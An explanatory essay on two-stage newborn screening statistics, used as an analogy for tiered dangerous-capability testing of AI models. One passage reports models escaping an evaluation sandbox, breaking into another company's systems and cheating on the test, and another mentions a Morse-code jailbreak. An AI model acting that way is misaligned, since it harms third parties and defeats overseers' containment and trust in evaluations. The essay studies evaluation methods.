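# Newborn screening and the two-stage testing of AI models for dangerous capabilities

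## How newborn screening and AI capability testing work

Newborn screening is a public health service that tests babies in the first days of life for serious, treatable conditions that do not show yet. In the United States it consists of a hearing test, a heart check and a laboratory test on a few drops of blood from the heel. The blood test covers nearly all of the conditions and works in two stages. A laboratory runs cheap tests on every baby's blood, and clinicians then do diagnostic tests on the few babies whose results look abnormal.

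Some organisations test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities in a similar order. They start with quick automated tests and bring in human experts and long experiments only where the quick results look worrying.

### From heel prick to diagnosis

A day or two after the birth, a nurse, midwife or technician pricks the baby's heel and lets a few drops of blood soak into a filter-paper card. The card also carries details such as the baby's name, sex and weight, and contact details for the parents and doctor. It goes to a laboratory, which may belong to the state, a university, a private company or another state (samples from remote parts of Alaska go to Iowa). According to *Newborn Screening in the United States* (2025), a review by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, the card should arrive within 24 hours of collection and the laboratory should finish every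 test by the baby's seventh day. Positive results for a few urgent conditions, such as the metabolic disorder maple syrup urine disease, should reach the baby's doctor by day five. Programmes often miss that target. Among the 18 that reported figures for 2022, the median programme delivered 57 per cent of its urgent results in time, and the slowest delivered 3 per cent.

The National Academies take their terms for the laboratory stage from the Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute, which writes standards for medical laboratories. Every baby's blood spot gets a *first-tier* test. This measures a marker, such as the amount of a particular amino acid, and the laboratory compares the result with the range typical of healthy babies. If everything is in range, the baby is *screen-negative* and testing ends. If a marker is out of range, many programmes run a *second-tier* test on the same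 blood spot, so nobody has to prick the baby again. The baby is *screen-positive* only if, once all this testing is complete, the risk is high enough to require follow-up.

Laboratories sometimes call a result *borderline* if it is out of range but close to the cut-off, which suggests moderate rather than high risk. If they cannot interpret a result, they report it as inconclusive and usually ask for a new blood spot. Second-tier testing differs from a *second screen*, for which some states collect a new spot from every baby, whatever the earlier one showed. The Wyoming Department of Health's *Informed Consent* rule, for example, requires staff to explain to parents why it matters to collect a second spot when the baby is about ten days to two weeks old.

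A screen-positive result goes to the programme's follow-up staff, who contact the baby's doctor and in some cases the family directly. The doctor then refers the baby for *diagnostic* (or confirmatory) testing, which establishes whether the baby has the disease. The standard definition requires a new specimen, not the original card. If testing confirms the disease, clinicians begin treatment or monitoring, and responsibility passes from the public health programme to the ordinary health care system. Programmes count babies who end up with neither a confirmed diagnosis nor an all-clear as "lost to follow-up", and use the percentage as a measure of their own quality.

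### Scale and legal form

Hamilton, Osterman and Gregory (2026), in *Births*, counted 3,606,400 US births in 2025, a provisional figure from federal birth records. About 98 per cent of babies are screened, though that estimate dates from 2012 and the National Academies found no newer national one. Blood-spot screening identifies a disorder in about 7,000 babies a year, or about 20 in every 10,000. The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that supports the state programmes, gives a higher total of about 12,900 infants a year with heritable conditions in its *National Newborn Screening Stakeholder Workgroup* (2026). The agency does not break that number down, but the federal list of conditions includes hearing loss and heart defects, which have their own bedside tests and probably account for much of the difference.

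The United States has 56 separate newborn screening programmes, one for each state, the District of Columbia and five territories. The federal government publishes a list, the Recommended Uniform Screening Panel, which now has 40 core conditions and 26 secondary ones that can be found while testing for the core ones. The secretary of health decides what goes on the list after a review of the evidence, but states choose which conditions to test for. HRSA reported that, as of May 2026, 85 per cent of programmes screened for 35 of the 40 core conditions.

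In December 2025, the government added Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a genetic disease that progressively weakens the muscles, to the list of recommended conditions. Some commenters objected that state laboratories could not pay for the testing. HRSA replied in *Addition of Duchenne Muscular Dystrophy to the Recommended Uniform Screening Panel* (2025) that a listing does not require states to start screening immediately. The Congressional Research Service's *The Advisory Committee on Heritable Disorders in Newborns and Children (ACHDNC)* (2025) explains that some states have laws that require them to adopt whatever the list contains. Others test for fewer conditions or for extra ones. States varied much more in the early 2000s, before the list existed, when some screened for 3 conditions and others for as many as 43.

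Most newborn screening programmes, though often called mandatory, let parents refuse for religious or other reasons. They do not ask for permission, however, and many parents do not know that they can refuse or that the screening takes place at all. Nebraska's law, reprinted in the Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 310* (2025), provides that all infants born there "shall be screened", with no opt-out. The bill, from state senator Ben Hansen, would have added an exemption, but the legislature postponed it indefinitely in April 2026, according to LegiScan's *Provide an exemption from newborn screening for certain diseases or conditions* (2025). In Public News Service's *Bill in NE would allow parents to 'opt out' of newborn screenings* (2024), Hansen counted Nebraska as one of three states without an opt-out. The Wyoming Department of Health, by contrast, requires staff to obtain a parent's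 informed consent before they take any blood.

### Phenylketonuria and the first programme

Newborn screening began with phenylketonuria (PKU), an inherited disorder in which the body cannot properly process the amino acid phenylalanine, which builds up and damages the brain. A low-phenylalanine diet prevents the damage if it starts in the first days of life. *Robert Guthrie and the Trials and Tribulations of Newborn Screening* (Levy, 2021) describes how Guthrie, a microbiologist in Buffalo, New York, developed the test. He had a son with an intellectual disability and a niece whose PKU was found too late for the diet to protect her. Guthrie adapted a bacterial test from cancer research so that it responded to phenylalanine, and found that it worked on blood dried on filter paper. In 1961 two hospitals in Jamestown, New York, sent him the first newborn specimens. New York's regional laboratories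 declined to adopt the test because they estimated that PKU affected one baby in 25,000 and thought that too rare to justify testing everyone. Massachusetts started a universal programme in the autumn of 1962 and passed a law in 1963. Its first 53,000 babies included 9 with PKU, about one in 6,000, which did much to persuade other states. The high early count was luck, as the tenth case did not appear until the programme had screened almost 100,000 more babies. The programme's director later told Levy that if those babies had come first, newborn screening might never have happened. *Newborn Screening for Hemoglobinopathies and Thalassemias* (Therrell, 2026) reports that 45 states required PKU screening by the end of the 1960s.

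### Testing an AI model for dangerous capabilities

In PKU, the substance that screening measures also causes the harm. People who test AI models have no such direct measure, so they have to observe what a model can do and then judge what it would let somebody achieve.

Dangerous-capability evaluations are designed for making that judgement. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, counts a skill as dangerous when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". An impressive skill may not meet that definition. For example, a model that can explain uranium enrichment does not give anyone centrifuges, though it might save time for a government that already has them. These evaluations are separate from alignment testing, which checks whether a model behaves as its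 developers intended, because a perfectly obedient model can still be dangerous if a criminal is giving it orders.

*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the testing methods of the AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body. It predates February 2025, when the institute changed its name from the AI Safety Institute. ("Frontier" models are the most capable at a given time.) The cheapest method is the automated question set. A question might ask why a yeast culture in a teaching laboratory has stopped growing and what the student should check first. A second language model marks the answers using an expert-written rubric, and the testers calibrate its marking against human experts' scores. Such tests are quick and can cover many subjects, but they do not resemble how people really use a model, and the institute warns against making strong claims based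 on them alone.

Agent tasks are also automatic, but longer. The testers give the model software tools and a way to recover from errors, and it works through a problem in many steps by itself. A common format is the "capture the flag" challenge, in which the model has to find a short piece of text hidden in a practice computer system. Scoring is simple because it depends only on whether the model finds the text.

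Expert red-teaming costs more because specialists have to spend time probing the model in a less scripted way. They may check whether it can help with each step of a defined scenario, or give it an open goal, such as the institute's example of "make a lot of money", and see how far it gets. Because the work is slow, it covers fewer subjects than automated testing, and testers usually run each scenario only once.

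The uplift study is generally the slowest method. Researchers compare people who have the model with people who have only existing tools such as internet search. In a harmless example, two groups of beginners might each plan a school chemistry experiment, with only one group given the model. CSIS reports two real studies in biology. In one, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable virology protocol. (Odds are the ratio of successes to failures. If one in five people had succeeded with the internet alone, 4.7 times the odds would mean that a little over half succeeded with the model.) The other study tested 153 people in a laboratory and found no significant effect of model access on whether they completed a multistage task. Being able to write a plan is evidently far from being able to carry it out. But the laboratory trial used models from mid-2025,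 and newer ones have long since surpassed them.

With every method, the score depends partly on the testers. A model may do badly because it lacks an ability or because the testers did not give it the right instructions, tools or extra training. Elicitation is the effort to draw out a model's best performance. The AI Security Institute conceded that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to draw out as much as a determined user might.

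Time is the other constraint, especially just before a release. The AI Security Institute therefore piloted three tiers of testing. The first consists of light automated tests, which take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. If these reveal anything concerning or surprising, the institute moves to a standard tier, which adds some manual work and takes one to two weeks. The third tier, used if necessary, is full red-teaming and perhaps an uplift study, which can take several weeks. The institute described the tiers as a work in progress and an ideal end state, so they are better evidence of its goals than of its established practice.

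A *capability threshold* is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards, such as tighter limits on what the model will answer or restricting access to approved users. The threshold describes what a model can do in the world, such as removing a barrier that currently stops malicious people, rather than a score on a test. The AI Security Institute hoped eventually to link each threshold to a set of evaluations and to define in advance which results would count as crossing it.

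### Sensitivity, specificity and the two kinds of error

A screen can wrongly flag a baby who does not have the condition (a *false positive*) or pass a baby who does (a *false negative*, or missed case). A missed case of PKU can lead to permanent brain damage. A false positive does less harm, but in the 1960s doctors described a "PKU anxiety syndrome" in parents who still believed their child might be impaired after repeat tests had come back negative.

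*Sensitivity* is the share of true cases that the screen flags. A screen that flags 95 of 100 babies with a condition has a sensitivity of 95 per cent and misses five cases. *Specificity* is the share of unaffected babies that the screen passes. A screen that passes 9,950 of 10,000 babies without the condition has a specificity of 99.5 per cent and raises 50 false alarms. The chance that a flagged baby has the condition depends on both numbers and on how common the condition is.

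The same terms apply to AI models with little change. A question set gives a false positive if a model answers laboratory questions well but gives a beginner no practical help. It gives a false negative if a model has the dangerous ability but scores low, perhaps because the testers didn't draw that ability out. The AI Security Institute listed it as an open scientific question how far its cheaper tests can replace the expensive ones, and where they produce false negatives.

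### Matching the parts

The two systems line up roughly as follows.

| Newborn screening | AI capability testing |
| --- | --- |
| Baby | Model |
| Marker in the blood | Score on a benchmark (a fixed set of questions or tasks) |
| Cut-off for the marker | Score that leads to closer testing |
| Disease | Dangerous capability |
| Diagnostic testing on a new specimen | Full evaluation, such as expert red-teaming or an uplift study |
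| Treatment | Safeguards |

Some of these pairs fit better than others. Every newborn is eligible for screening, but AI testers have to choose which models to test. In its first year, the AI Security Institute focused on systems likely to match or surpass the best then available, and suggested the amount of computing power used to train a model as one guide. It acknowledged that this could miss other risky systems. Models also change in ways that inherited diseases do not. A developer can add web search or further training after release, and the earlier score then comes from a version that is no longer in use.

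The comparison between a newborn's blood marker and a model's test score is even looser, because a model, unlike a blood spot, can respond to the test. In July 2026, the AI developer OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated environment and reached the internet. According to CSIS, they broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, and took information that helped them cheat on the evaluation.

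Whether a baby has PKU depends only on the baby's body, but how dangerous an AI model is depends partly on who uses it and what they already have.

The diet benefits the baby who tested positive, whereas safeguards protect other people. Safeguards also burden the developer, and ordinary users lose some of what the model could do for them. Parents of a flagged baby have every reason to want an accurate answer from the next test, but a company with a flagged model has a commercial reason to prefer a negative result. The AI Security Institute lists freedom from such conflicts of interest among the advantages of outside testers.

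## What a positive screen says about the chance of disease

Sensitivity and specificity describe how often a test is right when the baby's true condition is already known. A parent whose baby has screened positive wants to know how likely it is that the baby is ill. That probability is the *positive predictive value*, the share of positive screens that are true cases. For a rare disease it can be very low even when the test is excellent, because there are so many healthy babies that a tiny error rate among them can produce more false positives than true positives.

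### The arithmetic for one test

A hypothetical condition affects 1 baby in 10,000, and the screen for it has a sensitivity of 99 per cent and a specificity of 99.8 per cent. If a state screens a million babies, 100 will have the condition, and the screen will flag 99 of them. It will also wrongly flag 0.2 per cent of the 999,900 babies without the condition, or about 2,000. Of the roughly 2,100 families told that something may be wrong, 99 have an affected child, so the predictive value is 99 divided by 2,099, or a little under 5 per cent.

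The general formula does the same sum with proportions. If *Se* is the sensitivity, *Sp* the specificity and *p* the base rate, then

predictive value = (*Se* × *p*) ÷ [(*Se* × *p*) + (1 − *Sp*) × (1 − *p*)]

The numerator is the share of all babies who are affected and flagged. The denominator adds the share who are unaffected but flagged. *Prevalence threshold (ϕe) and the geometry of screening curves* derives the formula from Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability given new evidence.

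The same result is easier to work out in odds. The sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate (1 − *Sp*) is how many times more likely a positive result is in an affected baby than in an unaffected one. Here it is 0.99 ÷ 0.002, or 495. Multiplying the odds before the test by that number gives the odds after it, so odds of 1 to 9,999 become about 1 to 20. The test is informative even though its predictive value is only 5 per cent, because a positive result raises the baby's risk more than 400-fold from a very low starting point.

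For a rare disease, predictive value depends much more on specificity than on sensitivity. If the invented screen caught every affected baby instead of 99 in 100, its predictive value would barely change. If its specificity rose from 99.8 to 99.9 per cent, halving the false alarms, its predictive value would rise to 9 per cent. A negative result is already very reassuring, since only one of the nearly 998,000 babies who pass has the condition.

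A specificity of 99.8 per cent would be too low for real newborn screening, because programmes test for dozens of conditions at once. If a programme tested for 50 conditions at that specificity, and the tests erred independently, nearly one healthy baby in ten would get at least one false alarm.

### Adding a second test

Many laboratories therefore run a second-tier test before they flag anyone. Even if this test were worse than the first on both counts, with a sensitivity of 98 per cent and a specificity of 95 per cent, it would make a very large difference to the chance that a flagged baby has the disease.

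| | Babies screened | Positive on the first test | Positive on both tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With the condition | 100 | 99 | 97 |
| Without the condition | 999,900 | about 2,000 | about 100 |
| Share of positives with the condition | 0.01% | about 5% | about 49% |

The second test works so well because only babies who have already tested positive take it. About 1 in 21 of them is affected, compared with 1 in 10,000 of the babies who take the first test. But an affected baby now has to test positive twice, so overall sensitivity falls from 99 to 97 per cent, and screening misses two more of every 100 affected babies.

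The formulas for two tests in a row appear in *Time for a diagnostic sea-change*, a paper on tests for neglected tropical diseases:

overall sensitivity = *Se*₁ × *Se*₂

overall specificity = *Sp*₁ + (1 − *Sp*₁) × *Sp*₂

The second line covers the two ways a healthy baby can avoid a false positive, by passing the first test or by failing it and passing the second. In the example, overall specificity is 99.99 per cent. Neither result depends on the order of the tests, but the cost does. If the laboratory runs the cheap test first, it runs the expensive one about 2,100 times instead of a million.

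Adding stages can only lower overall sensitivity. Schleiss, Panther and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of Overall Sensitivity and Specificity across Different Newborn Screening Algorithms*, calculated this effect for congenital cytomegalovirus, a viral infection that can cause deafness. A saliva test with a sensitivity of 97 per cent followed by a urine test with 93 per cent gives 90 per cent overall. Some US states test only babies who have failed their hearing checks. When Schleiss and colleagues put two hearing checks before the virus tests, overall sensitivity dropped to 79 per cent, although none of the four steps was below 90. Even 79 per cent overstates the sensitivity of the hearing-first approach, because infected babies who hear normally at birth never reach the virus tests. Schleiss and colleagues call their results a mathematical exercise, and nobody had compared the approaches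 directly.

### When two tests make the same mistakes

The two formulas assume that the tests err independently among babies with the same true status, so that a healthy baby who failed the first test is no more likely than any other healthy baby to fail the second. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) call this a "strong assumption" in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*. It is often doubtful in practice. For example, premature birth can raise a marker in a healthy baby, and if it also disturbs the second test, that test will tend to repeat the first one's mistake.

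*Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of an intestinal disease in French sheep, gives a version of the formulas that drops the assumption. It adds a covariance term to each, which measures how much more often the two tests agree than they would by chance:

overall sensitivity = *Se*₁ × *Se*₂ + *c*(affected)

overall specificity = 1 − [(1 − *Sp*₁) × (1 − *Sp*₂) + *c*(unaffected)]

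If the two tests tend to agree about affected babies, the second test misses fewer of the true cases the first one found, but if they tend to agree about unaffected babies, more false alarms get through both stages.

When a disease is rare, the harm from agreement between the tests can easily outweigh the benefit. In the invented example, if the second test cleared only half of the 2,000 healthy babies who reach it, instead of 95 per cent, about 1,000 false alarms would remain and the predictive value would be 9 per cent instead of 49. In the worst case the second test would clear none of them, and the programme would have paid for a test that achieves nothing. Agreement between the tests could save at most one more affected baby, because the second test cannot catch more than 98 in 100. A laboratory that wants to know what a second test will add should therefore try it on babies whom the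 first test has flagged, because a specificity measured on ordinary healthy babies may be far too high.

### New York's results for 2025

New York's screening results can be compared with these calculations. According to the Wadsworth Center's annual report, *Newborn Screening Program*, the state laboratory screened 204,235 babies born in 2025 and referred 2,018 of them, about 1 per cent, for diagnostic testing. By June 2026, doctors had confirmed a disease in 662 of those referred, a count the laboratory labels preliminary. On these figures, about one referral in three was a true case.

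The real share is probably somewhat higher, because the report has no confirmed count for the 296 HIV referrals. The state's AIDS Institute publishes those cases separately. The HIV screen looks for antibodies, which pass from an infected mother to her baby whether or not the virus does. Without HIV, doctors confirmed 662 of 1,722 referrals, or 38 per cent. But 215 of those confirmed cases are thyroid problems that the report lists only as "other", separately from primary congenital hypothyroidism, the main target of the thyroid test. Excluding them lowers the share to 26 per cent.

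Results were similar in earlier years. The Wadsworth Center reported 626 confirmed cases among 1,711 referrals for 2023, and its *Cystic Fibrosis Algorithm Changes* gives 671 among 1,866 for 2024.

The average hides enormous differences between diseases.

| Condition, New York 2025 | Referred | Confirmed | Share confirmed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spinal muscular atrophy | 13 | 13 | 100% |
| Sickle cell disease (S/S type) | 110 | 93 | 85% |
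| Thyroid disorders, including "other" | 789 | 345 | 44% |
| Cystic fibrosis | 105 | 21 | 20% |
| Congenital adrenal hyperplasia (a hormone disorder) | 139 | 11 | 8% |
| Severe combined immunodeficiency | 146 | 7 | 5% |

In New York, the screen for spinal muscular atrophy, which destroys the nerve cells that control the muscles, had a predictive value of 100 per cent. The screen for cystic fibrosis, which clogs the lungs and digestive system, had a predictive value of 20 per cent, even though cystic fibrosis was the more common disease. It was confirmed in about 1 baby in 9,700, compared with about 1 in 15,700 for spinal muscular atrophy. The predictive values differed because of a very small difference in specificity. The 84 babies referred for cystic fibrosis without a confirmed diagnosis were 0.04 per cent of all the babies screened, so the specificity of that screen was about 99.96 per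 cent. The screen for spinal muscular atrophy produced no false alarms, so its specificity was 100 per cent.

Laboratories screen for spinal muscular atrophy by checking whether part of the gene *SMN1* is missing. That is the usual cause of the disease, and healthy babies hardly ever test positive for it. Cystic fibrosis screening instead begins by measuring immunoreactive trypsinogen, a substance made by the pancreas that is also high in many healthy newborns. New York then adds genetic tests. Sicko, Stevens and colleagues (2021), in *Validation of a Custom Next-Generation Sequencing Assay for Cystic Fibrosis Newborn Screening*, reported that the state's predictive value for the disease rose from 3.7 to 25.2 per cent when it moved to a three-tier method. Based on the invented example, one would expect extra tiers to bring an improvement of about that size.

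New York has had a perfect score for spinal muscular atrophy in more than one year. The state also confirmed all 5 referrals in 2023 and, according to the Wadsworth Center, all 13 in 2024. Elsewhere the record is good but not perfect. *Systematic Review of Newborn Screening Programmes for Spinal Muscular Atrophy* includes a worldwide overview of nearly 3.7 million babies, in which 288 of 307 positive results, or 94 per cent, were true cases. In a survey of US states, *Newborn Screening for Spinal Muscular Atrophy*, 21 states reported no false positives, and two states accounted for 391 of the 393 reported. Most of those came from Georgia, which had not separated inconclusive results from false positives. Screening for the gene deletion can also miss cases. *Analytical Study Showing a False-Negative Limitation of Deletion-Based Newborn Screening* describes a child who passed the screen at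 birth but had the disease because of a different combination of *SMN1* variants.

Screening for Krabbe disease, a rare and often fatal disorder of the nervous system, shows that most positive results can be false even when specificity is close to 100 per cent. *Newborn Screening for Krabbe Disease* reports that New York screened 517,514 babies from January 2021 to June 2023, with a specificity of 99.99 per cent. The state flagged 37 babies and counted one as a case, so the positive predictive value was 2.7 per cent. Kentucky screened about 405,000 babies, found two cases and had no false positives.

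### False alarms in other states and earlier decades

New York's one in three is much higher than the predictive values typical of US screening in the early 1990s. Kwon and Farrell (2000) examined US results from 1993 and 1994 for five disorders: phenylketonuria, galactosaemia, biotinidase deficiency, congenital hypothyroidism and congenital adrenal hyperplasia. Specificity was above 99 per cent for all five, yet predictive values ranged from 0.5 to 6 per cent. Overall, there were more than 50 false positives for every true case.

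Laboratories later adopted tandem mass spectrometry, which measures many substances in a blood spot at once, so they could test for far more metabolic disorders. *Expanded Newborn Screening*, a guide for family doctors, estimates that 12 to 60 babies receive a false positive for every one found to have a metabolic disorder, a predictive value of 2 to 8 per cent. *Postanalytical tools improve performance of newborn screening by tandem mass spectrometry* reports a slightly better predictive value of 10 per cent for California in the first half of 2012, with a false-positive rate of 0.26 per cent among 176,186 babies.

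Some programmes still have results like those of the 1990s. Upadia, Noh and colleagues (2025), in *Expanded Newborn Screening for Inborn Errors of Metabolism*, reviewed metabolic screening in Louisiana from 2005 to 2024. Leaving out two disorders, 11,894 babies screened positive and 342 of them had a disease. That makes a predictive value of about 3 per cent, or one true case in every 35 flagged babies. The paper gives the value as 4 per cent in one place and about one in 103 in another, but neither matches its counts. One in 103 is the share of *all* screened babies who were flagged, which shows that even specialists can confuse the chance of being flagged with the chance that a flag is right.

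Louisiana's false-positive rate was 0.93 per cent. In New York in 2025, referrals without a confirmed disease (again leaving out HIV) came to about 0.5 per cent of babies. Louisiana's rate was less than twice New York's, but its predictive value was only 3 per cent, compared with 38 per cent in New York. Most of that gap comes from the difference in base rates. New York's total includes thyroid disorders, sickle cell disease and other relatively common conditions, and about 1 baby in 310 had a disease on the list. The Louisiana study covered only rare metabolic diseases, which affected about 1 baby in 3,600. A programme's overall predictive value therefore depends as much on which diseases it screens for as on the quality of its laboratory.

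Programmes also count false positives differently. Mayo Clinic Laboratories counts a reported result as a false positive if it later proves normal and someone had to contact the family again. Some states do not count an abnormal result if a repeat sample comes back normal. New York recorded 18,065 borderline results in 2025. About 5,400 were for babies with harmless haemoglobin traits, but many of the rest led to a request for another blood spot, and those babies are not among the 2,018 referrals unless a later result was positive. New York would have many more false positives under Mayo's definition.

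No recent national figure shows the chance that a baby who screens positive has the disease. *Infants with Congenital Disorders Identified Through Newborn Screening* uses the total numbers of confirmed cases that states supplied for births from 2015 to 2017, and *Infants with Congenital Diseases Identified through Newborn Screening* continues the count up to 2020. Calculating that chance, the predictive value, also requires the number of babies who screened positive but turned out to be healthy.

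### The same sums for AI models

The same formula applies to screening AI models for a dangerous capability. Suppose, using invented figures, that 30 per cent of the models tested have the capability, and that an automated question set flags 95 per cent of those models and passes 70 per cent of the rest. Out of 1,000 models, 300 have the capability, and the screen flags 285 of them. It also flags 210 of the 700 that do not. The predictive value is 285 out of 495, or about 58 per cent.

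That is much higher than the newborn example's 5 per cent, but only because dangerous models were common to begin with. The AI screen is a far cruder test, since a flag from it multiplies the odds of danger by about 3, while a flag from the newborn screen multiplied the odds of disease by 495. The figure would be very different in a group with a different share of dangerous models.

| Share of models with the capability | Share of models flagged | Flagged models that have it | Passed models that have it |
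| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 31% | 3% | under 0.1% |
| 5% | 33% | 14% | 0.4% |
| 30% | 50% | 58% | 3% |
| 80% | 82% | 93% | 22% |

When the capability is rare, harmless models can produce most of the flags because they greatly outnumber dangerous ones. In the top row, the screen flags 297 of the 990 harmless models. Only 10 models are dangerous, so the screen cannot produce more than 10 true flags, however sensitive it is. With these accuracy figures, most flags are false whenever fewer than 24 per cent of the models tested have the capability. For the newborn screen, the equivalent threshold is about 1 baby in 500.

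The last column of the table has no real counterpart in newborn screening, where every disease is rare and a baby who passes is almost certainly healthy. If most frontier models had a dangerous capability, a pass would be much weaker evidence of safety. In the bottom row, more than a fifth of the models that pass are dangerous. A developer whose previous three models all crossed a threshold has little reason to be reassured when the fourth passes a quick test.

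False alarms accumulate when a model is tested for several capabilities, as they do when a baby is screened for several diseases. A harmless model that takes three such screens, for biology, chemistry and hacking, has only about a one in three chance of passing them all if the screens' errors are independent. A cheap test and the expensive one that follows it may also make the same mistake. A model might score well on both a question set and a longer written task because its training data covered the subject thoroughly, and still be no help to a beginner in a laboratory. The second test would then clear fewer false alarms than its specificity suggests, as in the example of the premature babies.

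The table also simplifies by keeping sensitivity and specificity fixed while the base rate changes. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) explains that real medical tests do not behave like that. A test developed among high-risk patients typically has lower sensitivity and higher specificity when doctors use it on the general population, where cases tend to be milder and people without the disease healthier. Something similar could well happen with AI. Small, weak models would probably fail a hard biology quiz, so the screen would rarely flag them by mistake, but it would be less accurate than its average on models close to the threshold.

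### Why nobody knows the real rates

Nobody has the data to replace the invented numbers with real ones. That would take a large collection of models, a reliable verdict on each, and screening results to compare with the verdicts. The verdicts are the hardest to get. New York can calculate a predictive value because diagnostic testing settles whether a flagged baby has cystic fibrosis, but *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) judged that tests of AI models were "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability". People often discovered what a system could do only after its release. One system, for example, reliably gave bomb-making instructions if the user asked in Morse code.

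The next edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), suggests that the problem persists. It says that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have all reported cases in which their evaluations could not rule out harmful biological, chemical or cyber capabilities. Such a result is a good reason to add safeguards, but it is neither a true positive nor a false one, so it cannot go into either part of the formula. The document also warns that most evaluations tend to underestimate the worst case. If so, some models that a full evaluation has cleared do have dangerous capabilities, and an initial screen's correct flags on those models would be counted as false positives.

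The accuracy of an evaluation also depends on what the developer lets the evaluators do. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often get limited access to a model, limited information about it and little time. They describe three levels of access, ranging from using the model only from outside to examining its internal workings, and argue that more access can reduce false negatives. A sensitivity measured at one level of access would therefore not hold at another.

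Two-stage testing makes the gap in the data worse, because if only flagged models get a full evaluation, nobody learns how many of the models that passed were dangerous. Fanshawe and colleagues warn that accuracy estimates from studies of this kind are generally biased unless the analysis accounts for the missing tests. Newborn programmes have the same problem, but affected babies missed by the screen usually fall ill eventually and come to a doctor's attention.

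Even if every verdict were correct, there would be too few models to measure a screen's accuracy precisely. Louisiana's figures come from 1.2 million babies, but only a small number of frontier models appear each year. Many of these are successive versions from the same few companies, so they are not separate cases as babies are. If a screen flagged all ten of ten dangerous models, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval for its sensitivity would still extend down to about 70 per cent, and that calculation treats the ten models as unrelated.

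The base rate depends on decisions that have no equivalent in medicine. It is high if a tester looks only at the newest and most capable models, very low if the tester includes every small model that anyone can download, and it changes if a developer redefines the capability threshold. It also rises as models improve. Phenylketonuria, by contrast, is about as common now as when Guthrie developed his test, so a programme can rely on last year's predictive value. The 2026 Singapore document cites studies in which frontier models outperformed experts with doctorates at helping with virology protocols and became increasingly able to carry out cyberattacks on their own. If a capability spreads from 5 per cent of the models tested to 30 per cent, the predictive value of the invented screen rises from 14 to 58 per cent, even if the questions stay the same.

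## How newborn programmes set cut-offs and cut false alarms

Most newborn screening tests produce a number, which the laboratory uses to decide whether to refer the baby. This is difficult because ill and healthy babies usually have overlapping levels of the marker being measured. For example, some babies with glutaric acidaemia type 1 (GA-I), a metabolic disorder that can damage the brain, have nearly normal levels of its marker, while some healthy babies have high levels, perhaps because their kidneys are immature. A cut-off low enough to catch the first group also flags the second. Adhikari, Gallagher and colleagues (2020) report in *The Role of Exome Sequencing in Newborn Screening* that, of 1,254 babies who screened positive for GA-I in California from 2005 to 2013, 43 had it, 87 had a different metabolic disorder, and the other 90 per cent had no metabolic disorder.

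### Choosing a cut-off

*Cut-Off Determinations and Risk Assessment Methods in Dried Blood Spot Newborn Screening*, by Mei, Orsini and colleagues, describes how public health laboratories set cut-offs. The laboratories test blood spots from unaffected babies to learn the normal range, check that the test is precise enough, and pick a provisional cut-off. They then try it on spots from babies known to have the disease and compare it with other programmes' values. Later they adjust it as they learn the diagnoses of screened babies.

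Laboratories often start with a percentile. Doctors usually define a normal range as the middle 95 per cent of healthy people, which leaves 2.5 per cent above it. A state with 100,000 births a year that used this range for screening would flag 2,500 healthy babies on a single marker. *An Approach to Re-evaluate the Reference Cutoff of the Parameters* therefore uses the 99th percentile, or the 1st for markers where a low value is the warning sign. But a percentile of healthy babies determines only the number of false alarms. To choose a good cut-off, a laboratory also needs to know how many affected babies fall on each side of it and how harmful each kind of mistake is.

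Suppose that a baby with a certain marker level has a probability *p* of having the disease. Let *F* be the cost of a false alarm, including the parents' anxiety and the clinic's time, and let *M* be the cost of a missed case, meaning the harm that early treatment would have prevented. Referring the baby has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*, and passing the baby has an expected cost of *p* × *M*. Referral is the better choice when

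*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*

which rearranges to

*p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

In this invented example, a state screens a million babies, of whom 100 have the disease.

| Marker level | Healthy babies | Affected babies | Chance of disease at that level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 60 | 989,900 | 1 | 0.0001% |
| 60–69 | 8,000 | 3 | 0.04% |
| 70–79 | 1,600 | 10 | 0.6% |
| 80–89 | 350 | 26 | 7% |
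| 90 or more | 50 | 60 | 55% |

If a missed case is 500 times as bad as a false alarm, the state should refer any baby whose chance of disease is above 1 in 501, or about 0.2 per cent. The chance is above that for babies who score in the seventies but not for those in the sixties, so the cut-off should be 70. The state will then find 96 of the 100 affected babies and raise 2,000 false alarms, for a predictive value of under 5 per cent. Raising the cut-off to 80 would avoid 1,600 of the false alarms but miss ten more affected babies, which the state considers as bad as 5,000 false alarms.

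So programmes have good reason to set cut-offs low, and a low predictive value does not show that a cut-off is wrong. Whether a cut-off is right depends on the chance of disease in babies right at the cut-off (0.6 per cent here), which is much lower than the average among all flagged babies.

The choice of cut-off depends heavily on how much worse a miss is thought to be than a false alarm. Someone who thought a miss only 100 times as bad would choose 80, and someone who thought it 5,000 times as bad would choose 60. Every cut-off implies some such ratio, even if nobody has worked it out. McGarry, Raraigh and colleagues (2025) note in *Cystic Fibrosis Newborn Screening*, a guideline from the US Cystic Fibrosis Foundation, that programmes have no established standard even for what share of cases a screen should find. They suggest at least 95 per cent.

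Some laboratories set their cut-offs too high. *Enhanced interpretation of newborn screening results without analyte cutoff values* (Marquardt, Currier and colleagues, 2012) describes a baby with a urea-cycle disorder, which stops the body from clearing ammonia. The baby passed the screen because the cut-off for the amino acid citrulline was too high, and the programme then lowered it by 25 per cent. Of the laboratories surveyed internationally for the paper, 63 per cent had a citrulline cut-off above the recommended range.

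### Cut-offs that move

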